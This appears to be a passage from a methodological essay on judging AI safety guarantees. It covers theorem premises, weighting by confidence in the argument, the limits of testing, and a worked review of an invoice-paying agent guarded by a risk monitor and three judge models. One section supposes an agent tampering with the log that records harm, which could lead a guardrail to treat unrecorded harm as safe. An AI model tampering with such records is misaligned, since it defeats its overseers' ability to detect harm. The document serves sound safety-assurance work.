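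The new premises concern training. As a simplified example, suppose dangerous predictors make up one in a billion of the possible predictors with a given accuracy, and training increases their share by at most a factor of 1,000. The chance of getting one is then at most one in a million. This conclusion depends on the evidence for the two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that there is no reason for training to favour them. Both arguments are plausible, but neither provides a measured value. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says that the researchers have proposed experiments to test those assumptions.

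### Premises that a running system can test

Some premises about the world produce evidence while the system runs, and others don't:

| Premise | What a running system can check |
|---|---|
| Physical limits hold, such as minimum braking | Measure them regularly |
| At least one theory on the list fits the observations | Compare its predictions with new data |
| The log records harm accurately | Compare it with a separate record that the agent can't alter |
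| The true theory has at least the assumed prior weight | Nothing |
| The model covers situations that haven't occurred yet | Nothing until they occur |
| The specification includes every harm that matters | Very little, so people have to review it |

In the doorway example without the 40% theory, a simple check would catch the mistake, because if the 10% theory were true, the camera would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of seeing 16 or more people in 40 intervals. Ammann includes such checks in the programme's plans. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn models with measurable error and correct them as they work.

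No such check can distinguish between two theories that make the same predictions. Suppose that under one theory the log shows whether harm occurred, and under a rival it shows only what somebody recorded. As long as the log works, both fit the data equally well. If the agent tampers with the log, later data will fit the rival better, so the guardrail may learn to treat unrecorded harm as safe. Bengio and colleagues point out in the oracle paper that, with a small enough cutoff, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

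A check that works may still raise the alarm too late to prevent harm. Suppose a betting monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit tests the theory that the chance of someone stepping out of the doorway is 10% in each interval. It multiplies its money by 4 when someone steps out and by 2/3 when nobody does. If the true chance is 40%, it will typically raise an alarm after about a dozen intervals. Nobody gets hurt if the robot waits while a camera collects the evidence, but if the robot is already passing the doorway at full speed in every interval, it will have hit about five people by the time the alarm is raised.

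## Weighing the premises and recording a verdict

A theorem gives the risk of failure if its premises are true and its proof is correct. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system also has to allow for the chance that the argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, then

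P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a theorem says that an agent fails in at most one run in a million. A reviewer is 99% confident that the argument is sound, and thinks the agent would fail in 1% of runs if it isn't. The total risk is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand. This is 100 times the advertised figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. As with errors in a world model, a better proof would barely help, but enough evidence to raise the reviewer's confidence to 99.9% would reduce the total to about one in 90,000.

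The adjustment matters mainly when the claimed risk is very low. The same doubts would barely have changed a bound of 5%.

Engineers who assess aircraft and nuclear plants have arrived at the same formula. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, but the other 10% have an accident on one flight in 100. Someone boarding a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in a thousand.

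### Are the extra numbers just guesses?

The obvious objection is that the reviewer made up the 99% and the 1%. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined published methods for quantifying confidence and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. People can also trust numbers over good judgement. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the space shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use this example, although they favour using numbers.

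The best reply is that leaving the numbers out is also a guess. Anyone who quotes "one in a million" as the risk has either set the chance of a flawed argument to zero or assumed that the system is just as safe when the argument fails. Both are much less plausible than the reviewer's guesses. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, already raise this problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that they usually make yes-or-no claims, so a decision-maker still has to ask how confident to be in them.

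A flaw in the argument could also mean the true risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the claimed risk is one in a million, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion, and their method raises it to one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that their method is wrong, the estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

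When a proof has several premises, the reviewer can add up the doubts about them to get an upper limit on the chance that at least one is false. This is the union bound. With five premises and a 1% doubt about each, that chance is at most 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this rule for whole safety cases, where several pieces of evidence may support the same claim, but it suits a theorem, which needs all its premises. Averaging the probabilities would be a mistake because it can hide a weak premise. If 19 premises are each 99% likely to be true and one is 10% likely, the average is about 95%, but the argument has at most a 10% chance of being sound.

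### Finding better numbers

Past errors give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

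A longer argument has more steps that could be wrong. One analysis of whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean the risk is higher than estimated.

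A method's track record is another source. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a way of building software that has succeeded in all n previous projects. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 10 successes, this probability is 92%. It takes 98 successes in a row to reach 99%, and few methods in machine learning safety have a record like that. Nobody seems to have measured how often the field's theorems are wrong, but 1% is probably too low an estimate for a new preprint. Small counterexamples disprove published bounds for unmodified image classifiers, for three-layer agents and for a jailbreak defence that shows a model random subsets of a prompt.

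The failure rate if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate. In the worst case it is 100%, and then a reviewer with 90% confidence in the argument can't put the total risk below 10%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) recommends adding fallback claims, weaker claims that could still be true if the main one is false. For an agent, 300 independent test runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, even if the theorem's premises about the agent were false. But a fallback helps only if it doesn't depend on the premise in doubt. If the reviewer doubts that future tasks will resemble the test tasks, more results on the same test tasks won't help.

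A record of safe operation can also lower the bound on risk. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and has no idea how often it fails otherwise. Before the system is used, the assessor can only bound the chance of failure on the next use at about 20%. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the bound falls to about one in 10,000. By then, the most worrying possibility is a failure rate of around one in 1,000, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already. This is a good argument for starting with a small deployment, provided that someone would notice a failure and that the first one would not be catastrophic.

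### Why testing alone can't show very low rates

Testing is not a practical substitute for a theorem when the acceptable failure rate is very low, because it would take too long. Butler and Finelli calculated the time needed for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If the chance of failure in a 10-hour flight is one in a billion, the average time to the first failure is 10 billion hours. The test would take about 114,000 years with 10 copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

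Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, the chance of another s hours without failure, after t hours without one, is

t / (t + s).

The same formula works approximately for runs. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the next 1,000 are all clean is 50%, and the chance for the next million is 0.1%. Anyone who is confident after such a short test must have been confident beforehand, and needs separate evidence for that earlier confidence.

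Fixing each failure and continuing the test doesn't solve the problem. A fix can introduce a new fault, so the team needs a long clean test after the last fix. Retraining a neural network is probably riskier than fixing ordinary software, because it can change the network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the failure. Progress also slows as the remaining faults become rarer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen as engineers removed bugs. If that trend continued, finding just the last bug they needed to remove would take about 340,000 years.

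AI agents are much easier to copy and speed up than aircraft. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run takes a minute, 1,000 copies can finish in about two days. But someone has to decide whether each run was a failure. At one minute per run, that takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. An automatic checker would be faster, but the test would then show only that the agent rarely fails in ways the checker can detect.

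Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe the same shift in conventional software. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, so the main doubts were now about the simulation and the program that judges the results. Littlewood and Strigini also explain that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, correcting readers who thought they had set a fixed limit.

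The tests may also be correlated, for example because many start from the same template. A cautious assessor can then become *less* confident in a bound as clean results accumulate, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This is probably because a very long run of clean results also suggests that the tests all check the same thing. The effect disappears if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults.

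### Stating premises so that people can check them

Reliability engineers usually can't avoid assumptions, but they have developed good ways to make them visible. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the probability that an image classifier gets the next random input wrong. The estimate requires tests of how often small changes to an input make the classifier wrong, and an "operational profile", which describes how often each kind of input will occur in use.

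As a simplified example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of daytime images and 2% of night images. If 10% of images come from night-time, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

If the true share of night images is 30%, the error rate is 0.67%, although the classifier hasn't changed. A paper that reports only the 0.29% leaves out the premise about night images. If the profile is written down, the operator can count night images every week and recalculate the error rate.

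The model also needs the right label for each changed image. Dong and colleagues get this by assuming that images of different classes are far enough apart that a small change never alters the right label. Their template for a safety argument turns each main step of the calculation into a claim that needs its own evidence. They work out what failure rate the classifier has to achieve by listing the hazards of the whole system and tracing how component failures could cause them.

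Machine learning conferences require much less than this. The NeurIPS checklist instructions, reproduced in *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), encourage authors to consider how assumptions such as independence might fail in practice. However, no checklist item, including the one on assumptions and proofs, requires evidence that the assumptions hold.

In *THINKSAFE*, a "yes" on the checklist item about assumptions and proofs tells a reader little about safety. The paper describes a way to retrain a reasoning model on its own safe answers, and its theorem compares how far different training data depart from the original model's outputs. The authors answer "yes" because they state their assumptions and include the proofs. But the theorem places no limit on how often the retrained model causes harm, and the authors warn against treating the model as robust to attacks. A better checklist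 would include a question about what evidence there is that each assumption holds for the system people will use.

### A scale of verdicts

A paper can contain several claims of different quality, so each claim should get its own verdict.

| Verdict | Evidence the reviewer needs | How the author can repair or improve the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A counterexample to the theorem, data that contradict a premise, or a headline that differs from what the theorem proves | Correct the proof or headline, or remove the false premise and report the weaker bound |
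| Vacuous | A useless system that meets the bound, or a bound that excludes nothing | Use a better denominator, collect more data, or report a second measure that the useless system would fail |
| Restatement | A trivial step from the assumed rates or properties to the conclusion | Measure the final failure rate on complete runs, or present the result as a calculation instead of a guarantee |
| Conditional, with checkable premises | A correct, nontrivial proof and a practical test for each premise that nobody has yet carried out | Carry out the tests, or make the premises true by design, for example by drawing the sample at random |
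| Substantive | A correct, nontrivial proof and evidence that the premises hold for the deployed system | State which changes to the system or its use would require new evidence |

Working through the table from top to bottom saves time. A counterexample may take ten minutes to find, and finding one makes a long study of the premises unnecessary.

Some correct theorems are hard to place on the scale because they have an important premise that nobody can check, such as "the model includes every way this agent could cause harm". The reviewer can record the claim as conditional, name the untestable premise, and make clear that accepting that premise is a matter of judgement.

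### A full review

Suppose a paper describes an agent that pays a company's invoices. Each run deals with one invoice in 12 steps. A monitor gives every proposed action a risk score and stops the run if the score is above a threshold. Actions that pass the monitor go to three language models, which act as judges, and the run stops unless at least two of them approve. The abstract says that the agent "fails at most once in a million runs". The paper and its authors provide this information:

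| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that pass the monitor, as a share of all steps | At most 0.1% | Conformal calibration on 6,000 steps from 500 runs |
| Harmful actions that each judge approves | 0.5% | 5 out of 1,000 benchmark actions for each judge |
| Relationship between the judges' errors | Independent | The judges come from different companies |
| Runs with a harmful action when there is no monitor or judge | 6% | 30 of the 500 calibration runs |
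| Harmless invoices that the full system pays | 91% | A separate test |

If the judges err independently, the chance that at least two approve a harmful action is

3 × 0.005² × 0.995 + 0.005³ ≈ 0.0075%.

The paper multiplies this by the monitor's rate and the number of steps to get 12 × 0.1% × 0.0075%, or 0.9 failures per million runs.

In this claim, a failure is an action that sends money or private data to anyone the company hasn't authorised. The unit is a run, and the 500 calibration invoices are a random sample of last year's. The claim therefore covers invoices like last year's, but not new scams designed to beat the monitor.

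Without safeguards, 6% of runs contain a harmful action, so a bound of 1% would rule something out, but a bound of 10% would not. The system also pays 91% of harmless invoices, so it isn't achieving safety by doing nothing.

The 0.1% figure for the monitor depends on the 6,000 steps being exchangeable data points, but steps from the same run tend to be related. If the runs are the data points, the smallest rate that 500 runs can certify is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

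Calibrating on whole runs would repair this. With a budget of 1%, the right threshold is the most permissive one at which the monitor passes a harmful action in at most 4 of the 500 runs, since (4 + 1)/501 is just under 1%. On average, the monitor will then pass a harmful action in at most 1% of future runs, regardless of how many steps each run has.

The reviewer finds that at least two judges approved the same action in three of the 1,000 harmful benchmark actions. If the judges' errors were independent, this would happen about 0.07 times on average, and the probability of it happening three or more times would be less than one in 10,000, so the premise of independence is false. The exact 95% upper limit on the rate at which the majority approves a harmful benchmark action is 0.77%.

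Multiplying 0.77% by the monitor's 1% gives 77 failures per million runs, assuming the judges do as well on actions the monitor missed as on ordinary benchmark actions, which may be easier. Suppose the monitor misses exactly four harmful actions in calibration, each in a different run. Even if the judges stopped all four, the upper limit on their miss rate would be 53%. The reviewer therefore leaves the judges out of the bound. The monitor's 1% still holds for the full system because the judges can only stop runs.

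**Testing the whole system.** The repaired system then runs on 1,000 more of last year's invoices, again drawn at random. People check every run and find no failures, so the failure rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This result does reflect the judges' contribution, because they are part of the system tested.

| Basis for the figure | Failures per million runs |
|---|---|
| The abstract | At most 0.9 |
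| Whole-run calibration and the judges' joint errors, if the judges and monitor err independently | About 77 |
| 1,000 clean runs of the full system | At most 3,000, with 95% confidence |
| Whole-run calibration of the monitor | At most 10,000, on average |

The best limit the evidence supports is more than 3,000 times the advertised one. The agent may still be far safer than that limit, because we would expect no failures in 1,000 runs if it failed once in a million.

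**Weighing the premises.** The 0.3% limit requires future invoices to resemble last year's and the people checking the runs to have noticed every failure. The reviewer is 90% confident of this, mainly because scammers may adapt. For a fallback, the authors hire testers who rewrite a scam invoice each time the system blocks it. The system fails in 3 of 100 such runs, and the exact upper limit is 7.6%. The total risk is then

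0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 7.6% ≈ 1.0%.

This is a cautious working figure, not a guarantee. The 90% is a judgement, and the calculation uses upper limits in place of the true rates. For the case where scammers adapt, it also assumes that every invoice is a scam.

The figure is still useful for deciding what to do next. Another 1,000 clean runs would reduce it only to about 0.9%, but evidence that halved the reviewer's doubt would reduce it to 0.67%. Requiring a person to approve the first payment to any new account would probably help more than either, because most of the remaining risk comes from scams that the monitor and judges haven't seen.

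**Recording the verdict.** The reviewer writes:

> The claim that "the agent fails at most once in a million runs" is wrong, because the judges' errors are not independent and 500 runs can't certify a rate of 0.1% per step. If nobody had checked the judges' joint errors, the step that multiplies their error rates would be a restatement. The claim that "on average, the monitor passes a harmful action in at most 1% of runs" is substantive for invoices like last year's. So is the claim that "with 95% confidence, the full system fails in at most 0.3% of runs." The claim that "the judges stop most harmful actions that the monitor misses" is conditional, and its premise should be tested by collecting 300 harmful actions that pass the monitor and counting how many the judges stop. The 0.3% limit should replace the claim in the abstract, which should also name the invoices the limit covers. New evidence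 will be needed if the agent, monitor, judges or prompts change, or if the company starts receiving different kinds of invoice.
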